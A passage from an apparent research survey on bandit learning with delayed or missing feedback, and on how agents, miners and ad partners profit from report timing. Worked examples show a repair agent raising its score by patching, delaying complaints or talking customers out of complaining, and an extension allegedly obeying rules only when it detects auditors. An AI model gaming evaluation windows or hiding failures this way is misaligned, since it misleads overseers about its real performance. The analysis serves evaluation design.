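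The learner needs nearly all the reports because each missing one widens the range. If 10% of an arm's results are missing, its range is ten points wide. The ranges of two arms are sure to separate only when their missing shares add up to less than the gap between the arms. The gap between the repair methods is 20 points, so the formula requires 95% of the reports on each. If 10% of reports never arrive, the learner never reaches 95% and the formula guarantees nothing. When the missing reports were a random sample, the same 10% raised the cost by only 11%.

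No algorithm can avoid the wait altogether. Lancewicki and colleagues constructed two problems with different best arms in which the early reports look the same. For both arms in both problems, a share 1 − 2Δ of the reports arrives immediately, with the same proportion of successes. No learner can distinguish the problems until the other reports arrive, so the regret is at least half the gap times the delay.

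Later work applies the two-sided filling to other problems. *Merit-based Fair Combinatorial Semi-Bandit with Unrestricted Feedback Delays* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2024) uses it to divide jobs among crowdsourced workers in proportion to their merit when higher-reward results may take longer to arrive.

All of this assumes that a failure eventually produces its own report. In *Stochastic bandits with arm-dependent delays*, a failure looks the same as a success that hasn't been reported yet, and the guarantee requires the learner to know in advance a limit on how common very long delays are.

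### Learning without reports on the best arm

The formula for optimistic-pessimistic elimination includes the best arm's delay, which is a weakness. To drop a worse arm, the learner must first establish that another arm is good. If no outcomes ever arrive from the best arm, its lower bound never rises above zero, and the learner may keep dividing its picks among all the arms indefinitely. Lancewicki and colleagues suggested a version that avoids this dependence by using only optimistic filling, but its loss from waiting is the sum of the delays of all the worse arms. They left open whether a learner could reduce that loss to the delay of the slowest worse arm alone.

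*Regret without Optimal-Arm Feedback under Reward-Dependent Delays* (Zhong Han, 2026) showed that it can, up to some logarithmic factors. Han's method, Balanced Historical Optimism, scores each arm by counting every missing reward as 1 and adding an allowance for chance, and it keeps the lowest score the arm has ever had. An arm is eligible if its score plus its allowance for chance reaches the highest score of any arm. The learner picks the eligible arm it has picked least often, which avoids UCB's problem of waiting out one arm's delay after another. It never drops an arm permanently.

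If the best arm never reports, filling in its missing outcomes keeps its score at the maximum, while reported failures lower the other arms' scores. The learner settles on the best arm because it has found the others to be worse.

The guarantee holds for any number c from 0 up to, but not including, 1. Let D be the time within which every worse arm reports all but a share cΔᵢ of its results. Leaving out constants, the regret is at most

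Σ log(KT) / ((1 − c)² Δᵢ) + D log² D / (1 − c)

Some of a worse arm's results can therefore stay hidden for ever, provided that the hidden share is smaller than the arm's gap. Han also proved a stronger version in which only hidden failures count towards that share. Counting a hidden success as a success introduces no error, so all of an arm's successes can stay hidden without misleading the learner.

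A developer who treats silence as success, as the billing agent's developer did, is filling in missing results optimistically. For choosing between options, Han's result implies that this is safe in the long run if all failures eventually come to light, or if each worse option hides fewer failures than its gap. In either case, the developer must also keep trying the other options as the method prescribes.

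### Two worlds with the same records

When the hidden share equals the gap, the guarantee no longer holds, and Han proved that no other method can provide one. Suppose a developer divides jobs between two agents. For each agent, 50% of jobs end in a reported success, 40% in a reported failure, and 10% in no report. In world 1, the unreported results are all successes for agent 1 and all failures for agent 2. In world 2, the reverse is true.

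| | Reported successes | Reported failures | Never reported | True success rate in world 1 | True success rate in world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 50% | 40% | 10% | 60% | 50% |
| Agent 2 | 50% | 40% | 10% | 50% | 60% |

The developer sees the same records in both worlds, so any rule for assigning jobs assigns them the same way in both. If the rule gives agent 1 a share s of 10,000 jobs, it loses 1,000 × (1 − s) successes in world 1 and 1,000 × s in world 2. At least one of these losses is 500 or more, and no rule can improve on tossing a coin for each job, which loses 500 on average in either world. Over a million jobs, the worst-case loss is at least 50,000. With K agents, T jobs and a gap of Δ between the best agent's success rate and the others', the worst-case loss is at least (1 − 1/K) × T × Δ, so the average loss per job doesn't shrink as the number of jobs grows.

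The proof also holds if the missing reports arrive after the last job instead of never arriving, because the records are still identical. A cut-off date can therefore create the same problem. As with Tsiatis's competing causes of death, more data of the same kind would not help.

The problem becomes solvable if only 5% of each agent's results are hidden and the gap is still ten points. In the worst case, the better agent's hidden results are all successes and the worse agent's are all failures. Optimistic filling then scores the better agent at 60% and the worse one at 55%, which is the right order. When 10% of each agent's results were hidden, both scored 60%.

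Learning is slow when the hidden share is close to the gap, because little of the gap remains visible. If the gap is 10%, hiding 5% leaves half of it visible and can quadruple the number of trials needed, while hiding 9% leaves a tenth visible and can multiply the number by 100. Han proved that no learner can avoid this rate of increase.

### What the protection costs

Han tested the method on four programs that recognise handwritten digits, with simulated reporting. In one test, a checking service reported every error but confirmed only 5% of the best program's correct answers. Among its returned results, the best program appeared to be right 66% of the time, less often than either of the two least accurate programs. When the second-best program's correct answers were hidden as well, a learner that relied on average returned results lost at least a third more than one that divided its picks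 equally. Balanced Historical Optimism lost 19% as much as an equal division. Hiding correct answers did not change its choices, because it counts unreported answers as correct.

The protection increases losses when it isn't needed. In four other tests on the same programs, the returned averages were accurate in the long run. Over about 16,000 rounds, the learner that relied on them lost 6% to 15% as much as an equal division, while Han's method lost about 40% as much. In 40 of 59 simulated reporting patterns, a simpler rule that always picked the arm with the highest optimistic score did better than the balanced method. Balancing helped most when there were many arms and the worse ones reported slowly.

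Han also proposed a variant that balances its picks only when many of the leading option's results are still unreported. It keeps the same guarantee and avoids the extra loss in some simple cases, but Han did not include it in the experiments. A developer with good reason to think that delays don't depend on outcomes would probably do better with ordinary averages.

### When silence is informative

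In Han's two worlds, a missing report could equally be a success or a failure. *Delay as Payoff in MAB* (Schlisselberg, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies the opposite situation, in which the delay is itself the result. When a network sends a packet, the time until the reply is both the result to be minimized and the delay in learning it. If no reply has arrived after 50 rounds, the learner already knows that the result is at least 50.

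The algorithm counts each unanswered packet as having taken at least the time elapsed since it was sent. It also checks for a buildup of unanswered packets on each route, since a large backlog suggests that the route is slow. It drops any route that appears slower than a set limit. If it drops every route, it doubles the limit and starts again.

Suppose three routes take 10, 200 and 1,000 rounds. When the first reply arrives after 10 rounds, the learner knows that the other routes are slower because no reply has come from them. Schlisselberg and colleagues proved that in this setting the extra regret from delay is on the order of the best arm's mean delay, here 10 rounds. For outcome-dependent delays in general, it can be on the order of the longest possible delay, here 1,000 rounds.

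The result is weaker when a long delay is good, as when a website wants readers to stay on a page. If the same three numbers are reading times, the best page keeps readers for 1,000 rounds. For the first 200 rounds it looks the same as the second-best page, because no reader has left either page. The extra regret is therefore of the order of the second-longest mean delay. Until a report arrives, the learner knows only that the delay is at least as long as the wait so far. That is enough to rule out slow routes quickly, but identifying the best page takes longer.

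A developer could score each repair by how long it lasts before failing. The theory would fit if customers reported every failure as soon as it happened. If they reported failures late, the score would include the reporting lag, and a repair would score higher the longer customers took to report its failure.

### When options share information

Many practical problems have too many options to learn about each separately. A linear bandit describes each option by n numerical features and assumes that its average loss is a weighted sum of them, so a result for one option gives information about the others. Schlisselberg, Zhang and Mansour (2026), in *Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay*, worked out when this sharing makes late reports more harmful.

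A delay that is unrelated to the loss adds regret of the order of the largest mean delay, regardless of the number of features, n. If the delay depends on the loss, the extra regret is larger by a factor of √n, which is ten for 100 features. Schlisselberg, Zhang and Mansour proved that this factor is unavoidable, apart from logarithmic terms. A missing result raises the estimates for some options and lowers them for others, so the learner must compute separate optimistic and pessimistic estimates for each option.

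Sharing also removes much of the benefit of learning from the absence of a report. *Contextual Linear Bandits with Delay as Payoff* (2025) extended the packet-routing model to linear bandits. Its guarantee depends on the longest possible delay instead of the best option's delay, and Schlisselberg, Zhang and Mansour showed that no better guarantee is possible in general. Even if the best option's outcome is reported immediately, the learner may have to find that option among many others whose reports all take a long time to arrive.

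### Delays that someone chooses

The guarantees for outcome-dependent delay all assume that each arm has a fixed joint distribution of rewards and delays. The distribution can be unknown and very unfavourable, but it does not change in response to the learner. An agent that learns the evaluation window and starts holding back reports of its failures breaks this assumption.

*Nonstochastic Bandits and Experts with Arm-Dependent Delays* (Van der Hoeven and Cesa-Bianchi, 2021) comes closest to removing it. An adversary chooses every loss and every delay, and can give the worst results the longest delays. The learner's guarantee depends on how many results are outstanding for the arm it is compared with, weighted by that arm's losses. The guarantee is strong against a good arm whose results arrive promptly, and weaker if they arrive late. For example, the best price for a block of shares may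 be a high one at which they sell slowly. If an arm's results never arrive, the number outstanding keeps growing and the guarantee can become worthless.

However, van der Hoeven and Cesa-Bianchi's adversary must fix everything before the first round, so it cannot adjust the delays in response to what the learner does. Schlisselberg, Zhang and Mansour allow an adversary to adjust delays during the run, but those delays cannot depend on the losses. They describe adversarial delays that depend on the loss as unexplored, even for ordinary bandits.

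Another line of work studies self-interested arms. *Strategic Multi-Armed Bandit Problems Under Debt-Free Reporting* (2025) lets each arm see the reward it has produced, decide how much to pass on, and keep the rest. The learner can offer a bonus at the end to encourage truthful reports. The arms choose the amount they report but not the time, and they cannot report more than they earned. This excludes overreporting, which matters most for AI agents because hiding a failure has the same effect as reporting a false success when a developer counts silence as success.

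Suppose one agent succeeds on 90% of jobs and reports everything, while another succeeds on 50% and hides all its failures. Optimistic-pessimistic elimination puts the first agent at 90% and the second between 50% and 100%. Both estimates are correct, but they overlap however many jobs the agents do, so the developer keeps dividing the work equally and gets 20 fewer successes per 100 jobs than if the first agent did them all. Balanced Historical Optimism scores the second agent at 100% and soon gives it nearly all the work, which loses about 40 successes per 100 jobs. Counting every missing result as a failure would favour the better agent here, but it would also penalise an agent whose successes go unreported.

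## When does it pay an agent to hurry, stall or hide a report?

Whether an agent gains by influencing reports depends on what it controls and on how the developer treats silence.

### The moves and the control they require

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a test for which variables an agent might have an incentive to control. An analyst draws an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. The agent can have an incentive to control a variable only if a path of arrows leads from the agent's decision through that variable to its reward. In one of the paper's examples, a program chooses posts for a user and earns reward for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect the clicks, so the program may gain by changing the opinions.

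The developer of a repair agent wants the agent's decisions to affect its reward only through the quality of the repair. Hurrying, stalling or hiding a report affects the reward in other ways.

| Move | What the agent must control | When it raises the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Report good results early | When successes reach the developer | Silence counts as failure |
| Delay bad results | When failures reach the developer | Silence counts as success, and the delay carries the report past the cut-off |
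| Suppress bad results | Whether failures reach the developer at all | Silence counts as success, or the developer leaves unreported cases out |
| Choose actions whose harm surfaces late | Only which action to take | Silence counts as success, and some options fail more slowly than others |
| Claim credit for outcomes about to be reported | Its own place in the record of who did the work | The attribution rule favours whoever acted last |
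| Leave before the report arrives | When its responsibility ends | Later failures count against someone else, or nobody |

Suppose a developer counts a repair as a success only if the customer confirms it within seven days. If 90% of repairs work and customers confirm them after exponentially distributed delays that average ten days, the agent scores 45%. It can raise its score to 68% without improving any repairs by reminding customers until the average delay falls to five days. If silence counted as success, the same reminders could only lower the score, because they might prompt a complaint.

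An agent can claim credit without influencing the outcome or the report, but it helps to know which results are about to come in. If the developer credits each solved ticket to the last agent that worked on it, an agent can look for customers who seem about to confirm a fix and add a trivial comment to their tickets. Advertising partners who earn a fee for each sale have a similar opportunity.

The test can show that an incentive is possible but not how strong it is. For that, the developer needs to know the failure rates and the delays.

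### A repair agent with a seven-day window

Suppose a repair agent earns a reward of 1 if nobody reports a failure within seven days, and 0 otherwise. It can make a durable fix, which fails 10% of the time, or a patch, which fails 60% of the time. When either fails, the time from repair to report is exponentially distributed, with a mean of two days for the durable fix and 60 days for the patch. That time includes both the wait before the failure and the reporting lag.

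If a repair fails with probability p and the mean delay is m days, the expected reward under a window of w days is

1 − p × (1 − exp(−w/m))

For the durable fix, 97% of failures are reported within seven days, so the expected reward is 1 − 0.10 × 0.970, or 0.903. For the patch, only 11% of failures are, so the expected reward is 1 − 0.60 × 0.110, or 0.934. Over 1,000 repairs of each kind, patches earn the agent about 31 more rewards but produce 500 more failures.

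A longer window corrects the ranking, but the length needed depends on the patch. The last column of the table shows what happens if the agent can double the patch's mean delay to 120 days, perhaps by adding a workaround that hides the fault for longer.

| Evaluation window | Durable fix | Patch | Patch with doubled delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.903 | 0.934 | 0.966 |
| 11 days | 0.900 | 0.899 | 0.947 |
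| 22 days | 0.900 | 0.816 | 0.899 |
| 90 days | 0.900 | 0.534 | 0.683 |
| No limit | 0.900 | 0.400 | 0.400 |

The durable fix overtakes the ordinary patch at about 11 days and the slower patch at about 22. By then people have reported nearly all the durable fix's failures, which are 10 in every 100 repairs. The patch falls behind once people have reported 10 of its 60 failures per 100 repairs, which takes about 18% of its mean delay. The window therefore has to grow in proportion to the delay. A 30-day window would favour any patch of this kind with a mean delay above about 165 days.

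An agent that can interfere with reports can raise its score without using the patch. Suppose it makes only durable fixes but delays every complaint by five days by asking the customer for more details. Under the seven-day window, its score rises from 0.903 to 0.937, slightly more than it would get from patching. If it instead talks half of the dissatisfied customers out of complaining, it scores 0.952. A 22-day window removes almost all the benefit of delaying complaints, but it can't count complaints that customers never made, so an agent that discourages them would still score 0.95.

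### How training selects the patch

An agent can come to prefer the patch without knowing that the window exists. Consider a simple learner that stores only its odds of choosing the patch and its average reward so far. If a repair earns more than the average, the learner becomes slightly more likely to make that kind of repair again. If it earns less, the learner becomes slightly less likely to. Let p be the current probability of choosing the patch and η the size of the adjustments. Under the simplest version of this rule, known as a policy gradient, each repair changes the logarithm of the odds by an average of

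η × p(1 − p) × (0.934 − 0.903)

The window affects this expression only through the two scores. The learner has no clock and no estimate of when patches fail. As long as it still tries both kinds of repair, the expression is positive and patches become more common.

If the learner starts by choosing each repair half the time and η is 0.01, it chooses the patch 90% of the time after about 43,000 repairs. Its true success rate has then fallen from 65% to 45%, but its average score has risen from 0.918 to 0.931, so a developer who watched only the score would think the agent was improving.

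Training would strengthen a habit of making small edits as readily as a plan to beat the deadline if both led to patches. Dharna and colleagues describe a case in which nothing could have represented the scoring window. Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit that would produce a steady electrical wave. The algorithm kept the circuits that scored well, and the scoring function rewarded output that looked stable over a two-millisecond sample. One circuit scored almost perfectly although its frequency fluctuated rapidly. It was working as a radio receiver, amplifying signals from nearby computers, and those signals stayed stable for about two milliseconds.

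An agent gains nothing by representing the window if its length is fixed, but it could gain if the length varies. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues that reinforcement learning in varied situations tends to favour general motives, such as seeking reward, over habits that work in only some of them. Suppose half of the repair agent's jobs have a seven-day window and half have a 30-day window. An agent that always patches scores 0.849, one that always makes durable fixes scores 0.902, and one that checks the window and chooses accordingly scores 0.917.

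*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) proposes that training on outcomes is the main cause of reward-seeking, since keeping track of the grader is useful under almost any reward. It cites earlier work showing that OpenAI's o3 model reasoned more about its grader as reinforcement learning went on. That finding is about graders in general and is little evidence of whether models keep track of reporting dates.

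### Managers who know when they will be judged

Varas (2018), in *Managerial Short-Termism, Turnover Policy, and the Dynamics of Incentives*, models a manager who keeps track of the date and can finish a project sooner by lowering its quality, which the employer cannot observe perfectly. The manager's choice resembles the choice between a patch and a durable fix. The employer in the model responds by making pay depend on long-term outcomes.

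In investment funds, the hidden harm can be a rare but large loss. Makarov and Plantin (2015), in *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling*, model fund managers who take such hidden risks to appear skilled for a time, and impatient managers are more likely to do so. Foster and Young (2010), in *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers*, showed that postponing bonuses and reclaiming past ones would not eliminate this kind of gaming.

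Replacing an agent before a report arrives has the same effect as shortening the window. Suppose the developer of the repair agent waits 90 days before scoring each repair, but replaces the agent on a fixed date and scores any unfinished cases on the reports received by then. The durable fix scores higher for a repair made 60 days before the replacement, but the patch scores higher for one made five days before, because the window is then only five days. An agent that knows the date therefore scores higher if it starts patching about 11 days before it. *CEO Horizon, Optimal Pay Duration, and the Escalation of Short-Termism* (Marinovic and Varas, 2019) finds a similar pattern in a model where chief executives manipulate their performance measures more in their final years in office.

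People also hold back good news when disclosing it would make them worse off. *Screening for breakthroughs* (Curello and Sinander, 2020) gives the example of a manager who notices that a subordinate has acquired a new skill. Headquarters would like to know, but might then move the subordinate to another team, so the manager has a reason to keep quiet. In the model, the agent can prove that a breakthrough has happened but chooses when to do so. The best schemes make the agent indifferent at every moment between disclosing and waiting. In an important special case, they do this by treating the agent generously up to a deadline, and poorly after it if the agent has not disclosed by then.

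### Bitcoin miners who hold back solutions

Bitcoin mining provides a formal case in which an agent chooses only when to report. Miners compete to solve a cryptographic puzzle, and the winner earns newly created coins. A small miner might wait years for a solution, so most miners join pools that divide the rewards. As of 2021, the ten largest pools supplied almost 90% of the network's computing power, according to *On Reward Sharing in Blockchain Mining Pools* (Can, Hougaard and Pourpouneh, 2021).

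To measure how much work each miner does, a pool also collects solutions, called shares, to an easier version of the puzzle. On average, one share in D also solves the full puzzle. When a miner reports a full solution, the pool collects the reward, divides it and starts a new round with the share count at zero.

Schrijvers, Bonneau and colleagues, in *Incentive Compatibility of Bitcoin Mining Pool Reward Functions*, ask when a miner who has found a full solution would do better to wait. Let x be the list of how many shares each miner has reported, and Rᵢ(x) the fraction of the reward that miner i would receive. Let αⱼ be miner j's fraction of the pool's computing power, and x + eⱼ the same list with one more share from miner j. A payment rule gives miner i no reason to wait if, for every possible list,

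Σⱼ αⱼ × [Rᵢ(x + eⱼ) − Rᵢ(x)] ≤ E[Rᵢ] / D

The left side is the expected increase in miner i's payment from letting the round run for one more share. The right side is the cost of waiting, which is what miner i would expect to earn if the pool put that share's worth of work into the next round. Schrijvers and colleagues proved that if waiting for one more share is never profitable, waiting for several is never profitable either.

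The obvious way to divide the reward is in proportion to shares. A miner with s of the k shares receives s/k, and the condition becomes

(α − s/k) / (k + 1) ≤ α / D

A miner who has been unlucky early in a round can gain by delaying a report. Suppose a miner has half the computing power but only two of the first ten shares, one of which is a full solution, and D is 20. Reporting now pays 2/10 of the reward. If the miner waits for one more share, its portion is equally likely to become 3/11 or 2/11, an average of 0.227. The gain of 0.027 is larger than the cost of the delay, 0.5/20 = 0.025. The miner should hold the solution until it finds another share or the others have found three more.

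A miner doesn't always profit from delay when its fraction of the shares is below its fraction of the computing power, although *FiberPool* (2025) describes delay as profitable in every such case. A miner with half the computing power and three of the ten shares would gain only 0.018 by waiting and should report at once. Once the pool has received D shares, no miner gains by waiting.

This calculation ignores the risk that someone else reports a full solution first. Schrijvers and colleagues state that the example still works when they include that risk, but their formula seems to be missing a minus sign. With the sign corrected, the gain falls to 0.023 and the miner should report. A miner whose full solution is its only share out of the ten would gain 0.032 and should still wait, so their conclusion about proportional payment still holds.

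### Payment rules that remove the gain

A pool can avoid the problem by paying a fixed 1/D for every share. A miner then neither gains nor loses by waiting. But in a long round the pool may have to pay out more than it has earned, so it needs large reserves to avoid bankruptcy.

Schrijvers and colleagues designed a rule that always pays out exactly the reward received. A miner with s of the k shares receives

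s / max(k, D)

and whoever reports the full solution also receives a bonus of

1 − k / max(k, D)

Until the pool has received D shares, each share pays 1/D and the miner who reports the solution gets the remainder as a bonus. If that miner waits for one more share before reporting, the bonus falls by 1/D, and the miner has only a probability α of finding that share and earning 1/D for it. Waiting therefore changes the miner's expected payment by (α − 1)/D, which is never positive. After D shares, the bonus is zero and the rule is the same as proportional payment, which no longer rewards waiting at that point.

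The table applies the three rules to the miner with two of the ten shares.

| Payment rule | Report now | Wait for one more share | Change | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 0.200 | 0.227 | +0.027 | 0.025 |
| Fixed payment per share | 0.100 | 0.125 | +0.025 | 0.025 |
| New rule | 0.600 | 0.575 | −0.025 | 0.025 |

The new rule pays each miner the right amount on average, but less steadily than proportional payment does, because about 37% of the money goes to those who find full solutions. In a simulation, a miner with a thousandth of the computing power was almost certain to earn a tenth of one block's reward within 150 rounds under proportional payment and within 200 under the new rule. The same miner working alone would have needed about 7,000 rounds.

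Some pools instead divide each reward among the last N shares, whichever round they came from. Reporting a solution doesn't reset the count in these pools. Schrijvers and colleagues showed that miners then report solutions immediately if N is at least D.

Paying across rounds also helps with an older problem, that of miners leaving a pool partway through a round. Under proportional payment, shares from early in a round are worth more on average than later ones, so a miner can earn more by joining at the start of each round and then moving to another pool. *Analysis of Bitcoin Pooled Mining Reward Systems* (2011) calculates that miners who stay throughout could lose up to 43% of the reward they are due.

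### From miners to AI agents

The nearest equivalent in AI would be an agent that decides when its own evaluation ends. Suppose a developer scores a batch of work by its success rate, and the agent chooses when to submit the batch. Like the miner, the agent can improve its score without doing better work, by submitting early after a lucky start and continuing after an unlucky one.

Several of the model's assumptions do not hold in AI training. A pool can check a solution immediately, so miners can hold solutions back but cannot fake them, whereas a repair agent can report a success that never happened. The pool also knows D, and when a miner reports does not affect how often it finds shares. The developer of a repair agent may not know the failure rates or the delays, and both depend on which repair the agent chooses.

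The miner loses something by waiting to report a solution, because the whole pool keeps working on a puzzle it has already solved. An agent that handles thousands of tickets at once may lose nothing by leaving a complaint unanswered, in which case even a tiny gain makes the delay worthwhile.

The model also assumes that miners know when they have found a solution and work out whether to report it. A trained agent may do neither, but the condition can still indicate which behaviour training would reinforce, provided that the agent sometimes reports solutions and sometimes withholds them.

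The new payment rule is harder to apply to AI agents because it rewards prompt reports of good news. To get failures reported promptly, a developer would have to reward the agent for reporting them. A repair agent could easily cause failures to collect that reward, whereas miners cannot produce solutions at will to collect their bonus.

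## How have advertising partners exploited the timing of credit?

In online advertising, companies have often accused partners of claiming credit for outcomes that would have happened anyway. The partners are businesses, so the cases apply to AI agents only by analogy, but they show what can go wrong when payment goes to whoever acted last before an outcome was reported.

### How an ad network earns credit for an install

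A company that wants people to install its app often hires ad networks, which place its ads in other apps and earn a fee for each install the ads bring in. A measurement firm works out which network has earned the fee:

1. A user clicks an ad, and the network that placed it reports the click to the measurement firm.
2. The user downloads the app from a store such as Google Play.
3. The user opens the app for the first time, and code inside the app reports the install.
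4. The measurement firm looks up the clicks on record for that phone and credits the install to the latest one, provided that it falls within a set window, such as seven days.

The industry calls this rule last-click attribution. If no click occurred within the window, the install counts as organic and nobody earns a fee.

In mobile app advertising, the outcome occurs when a user downloads the app, but it is reported when the user first opens it. AdExchanger's *Google Shares Play Store Data To Stamp Out Mobile Click Injection Fraud* explains that measurement firms assign credit only at the first opening, so a click that arrives after the download can still receive credit. That click cannot have influenced the user's decision to install the app, because the user had already made it.

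A network can also invent clicks. The expected payment for a false click is

fee × P(first opening within the window) × P(no later click before it)

Both probabilities are higher when the user is about to open the app. A network can therefore profit by making a huge number of claims that are each unlikely to succeed, or a few that are almost certain to succeed.

### Claims made early and claims made late

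In click flooding, a network reports large numbers of clicks that users never made and waits for some of those users to install the app on their own. Suppose 5,000 of a city's million phone owners install an app each week without seeing an ad, and a network reports one false click a week for each of 200,000 phones in the city. About 1,000 of the installs will happen on those phones. With a seven-day window, the network gets credit for nearly all of them, or about one install for every 200 false clicks.

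In click injection, a fraudulent app already on the phone detects that another app is being installed and sends a false click before the user opens the new app. One click is usually enough to get credit for the install. According to Adex, a company that sells fraud detection, this happens only on Android phones.

The two practices leave opposite patterns in the click-to-install time. Measurement firms usually count this time from the click to the first opening of the app, so it is a delay between the action and the outcome rather than a lag in reporting.

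| | Honest clicks | Click flooding | Click injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the click comes | Before the user decides to install | At a time unrelated to the decision | After the download has started |
| Click-to-install time | Usually minutes or hours, sometimes days | Spread evenly across the window | Often seconds |
| Clicks for each credited install | Depends on the ad | Very many | About one |

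People who click an ad because they want the app tend to install it soon afterwards, but not instantly, because the phone has to download it. In the flooding example, only 14% of the credited installs come within a day of the false click and 0.6% within an hour. Adex, a vendor, reports that injected clicks often come three to ten seconds before the install, but this figure is not peer-reviewed.

Neither pattern is conclusive. A legitimate ad can take days to persuade someone, and an injected click can look ordinary if the user downloads the app but doesn't open it until the next day.

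Click flooding mostly takes credit for organic installs, while click injection also takes it from other networks. If a user clicks a real ad two hours before opening the app, a false click sent once a week has only about a 1% chance of falling between that click and the opening, but an injected click almost always falls there.

### Uber's lawsuits

Uber bought much of its mobile advertising through the agency Fetch. Quartz's *Uber's organic user growth is even better than it thought* reports Uber's claim that it paid Fetch $82.5 million from 2016 to early 2017. Uber suspended the campaign in March 2017. According to AdExchanger's *Is Uber's New Ad Fraud Lawsuit Futile Or Game Changing?*, Uber alleged that total installs did not drop substantially. Installs credited to mobile ads fell, but organic installs rose by almost the same number.

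That is what one would expect if the networks had been claiming credit for organic installs. Something else could have raised organic installs that month, so the evidence is weaker than a randomised test, but a coincidental rise of the same size seems unlikely.

Uber sued five networks in 2019, alleging they had received $70 million through Fetch for fraudulent or worthless advertising. One network, YouAppi, had reported 55,430 clicks a day from a flashlight app with 54,735 daily users. If the figures are right, the average user clicked an Uber ad about once a day, which points to flooding. Tech.co's *How Uber's Ad Fraud Lawsuit Highlights a Billion-Dollar Brand Problem* describes the opposite pattern in Uber's data, with users logging in two seconds after clicking an ad.

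Tremor, which owned another of the five, Taptica, agreed in December 2020 to pay Uber $1.7 million to settle the lawsuit. Alliance News' *Tremor To Pay USD1.7 Million To Settle Uber Lawsuit* (2020) notes that no court had found wrongdoing.

Uber had earlier sued Fetch itself in federal court but dropped that case in December 2017, as Stempel (2018) reported. Fetch then sued Uber over unpaid bills. A federal judge put Fetch's claims on hold because they duplicated a case in state court, according to Courthouse News' *More Uber Disputes*.

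Uber's dispute with Phunware, another network that ran its ads, went furthest. Phunware sued over unpaid invoices in 2017, and Uber countersued. According to AdExchanger's *Inside Uber's Fraud Suit Against Phunware*, Uber alleged that the scheme cost $17 million. Uber also claimed that two Phunware employees had investigated and found that most installs credited to Phunware came from click flooding.

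In August 2020 the court struck out Phunware's complaint and its defence to Uber's claims (Phunware, *Settlement Agreement and Mutual General Release*, 2020). Reed Smith (2021), the law firm that represented Uber, says the court did this because Phunware had destroyed evidence, including a whistleblower's files and logs of where the ads had run. The firm adds that the court then entered a default judgment for Uber.

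The two sides settled that October for $6 million. Phunware paid $4.5 million and its insurers paid the rest. All parties denied wrongdoing. Uber's claims ended in October 2021, after the last payment, according to Phunware's *Form 8-K* (2021). The court had penalised Phunware for its conduct in the lawsuit. No trial established how many of the installs were false.

### Browser extensions at the checkout

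Online shops use last-click attribution to pay affiliates, the bloggers, YouTubers and others who recommend products. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss Second Amended Complaint* (2026) explains the usual arrangement. When a shopper follows an affiliate's link, the shop stores that affiliate's code in the shopper's browser. If the shopper later follows another affiliate's link, the new code replaces the old one. At checkout, the shop pays the whole commission to the affiliate whose code it finds.

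PayPal's Honey, a free browser extension that looks for discounts, opens a window at the checkout. By then the shopper has usually chosen what to buy, so Honey is well placed to supply the last click. Affiliates suing PayPal allege that when a shopper interacts with the window, Honey briefly opens a hidden tab that replaces their affiliate code with PayPal's. They allege that until at least December 2024 it did this even when it found no discount or the shopper just closed the window.

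The court dismissed an earlier version of the complaint in November 2025. It accepted PayPal's argument that the lost commissions were traceable to the last-click system, which PayPal does not control, rather than to Honey. It also found that the affiliates had not shown their contracts entitled them to the money.

The affiliates returned to court with contract terms and two test purchases of Dell products. Their expert followed the same affiliate's link both times, once with Honey and once without. The affiliate received a commission only for the purchase made without Honey. On June 22, 2026, the court allowed every claim to proceed. At this stage a court assumes that the allegations are true, so the ruling is not a finding that PayPal did anything wrong. The Performance Marketing Association, a trade body, gives late 2027 as the tentative trial date.

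The test purchases suggest that Honey can redirect a commission, but it may still deserve some of the commissions it receives. PayPal argues that many purchases would not have happened without Honey's coupons and rewards. The court said this might affect the amount of damages but did not prevent the affiliates from suing.

Other cases have had mixed results. In June 2025 a Virginia judge let affiliates proceed with similar claims against the bank Capital One, which denies that its extension replaces tracking codes or wrongly takes credit for commissions (Stempel, 2025). The bank settled that September without admitting liability. In March 2026 a New York court dismissed computer-fraud claims against the RetailMeNot extension, reasoning that shoppers had authorised its actions by choosing to use it.

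Affiliate networks, which run payment schemes for many shops, have tried to limit last-minute claims with stand-down rules, which forbid an extension from prompting the shopper if another affiliate's code is already present. The lawsuit alleges that Honey obeyed these rules only when it judged the user likely to be a tester or auditor. PPC Land's *Honey loses 7,000 merchants as judge lets creator lawsuit proceed* (2026) lists the alleged clues, including the account's age, its cashback points and whether the browser had visited an affiliate network's website. If the allegation is true, ordinary audits would have shown Honey following the rules while it broke them for real shoppers.

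In January 2026 the network Rakuten expelled Honey, and two other networks, Impact.com and Awin, announced that their investigations had found breaches of their policies. These findings come from private companies that earn money from the affiliates they supervise. PayPal, which bought Honey in 2020, responded that the code responsible predated the purchase and appeared to affect less than 0.1% of traffic, and that it had switched the code off. According to PPC Land, a video investigator objected that PayPal could change the rules remotely, so the share may have been much higher in earlier years. Honey returned to Rakuten in May after adopting software that checks for other affiliates' codes.

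### Remedies for the timing and for the credit rule

Some remedies change when a partner can make a claim or when the advertiser receives a report, and others change what the partner has to do to earn credit.

| Remedy | What it changes | Click flooding | Click injection | Claims at the checkout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted download times | Timing | No effect | Blocks most of it | No effect |
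| Shorter window | Timing | Takes more false clicks | No effect | No effect |
| Delayed reports | Timing | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Stand-down rules | Credit rule | No effect | No effect | Blocks them if the extension complies |
| Payment based on randomised tests | Credit rule | Removes most of the gain | Removes most of the gain | Removes most of the gain |

In November 2017, Google began giving app developers the time at which each download from its store started (Google, 2017). According to Adjust's *Click Injection filtering*, the measurement firm treats a click that arrives after this time as likely click injection. In effect, this moves the deadline for claiming credit from the report time back to the start of the download.

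Google records these times on its own servers as well as on the phone, so a wrong clock on the phone won't necessarily mislead the measurement firm. For most other app stores, Adjust knows only when the install finished, so a false click sent during the download could go undetected. Even Google's record can't rule out a false click sent while the user is still viewing the app's store page.

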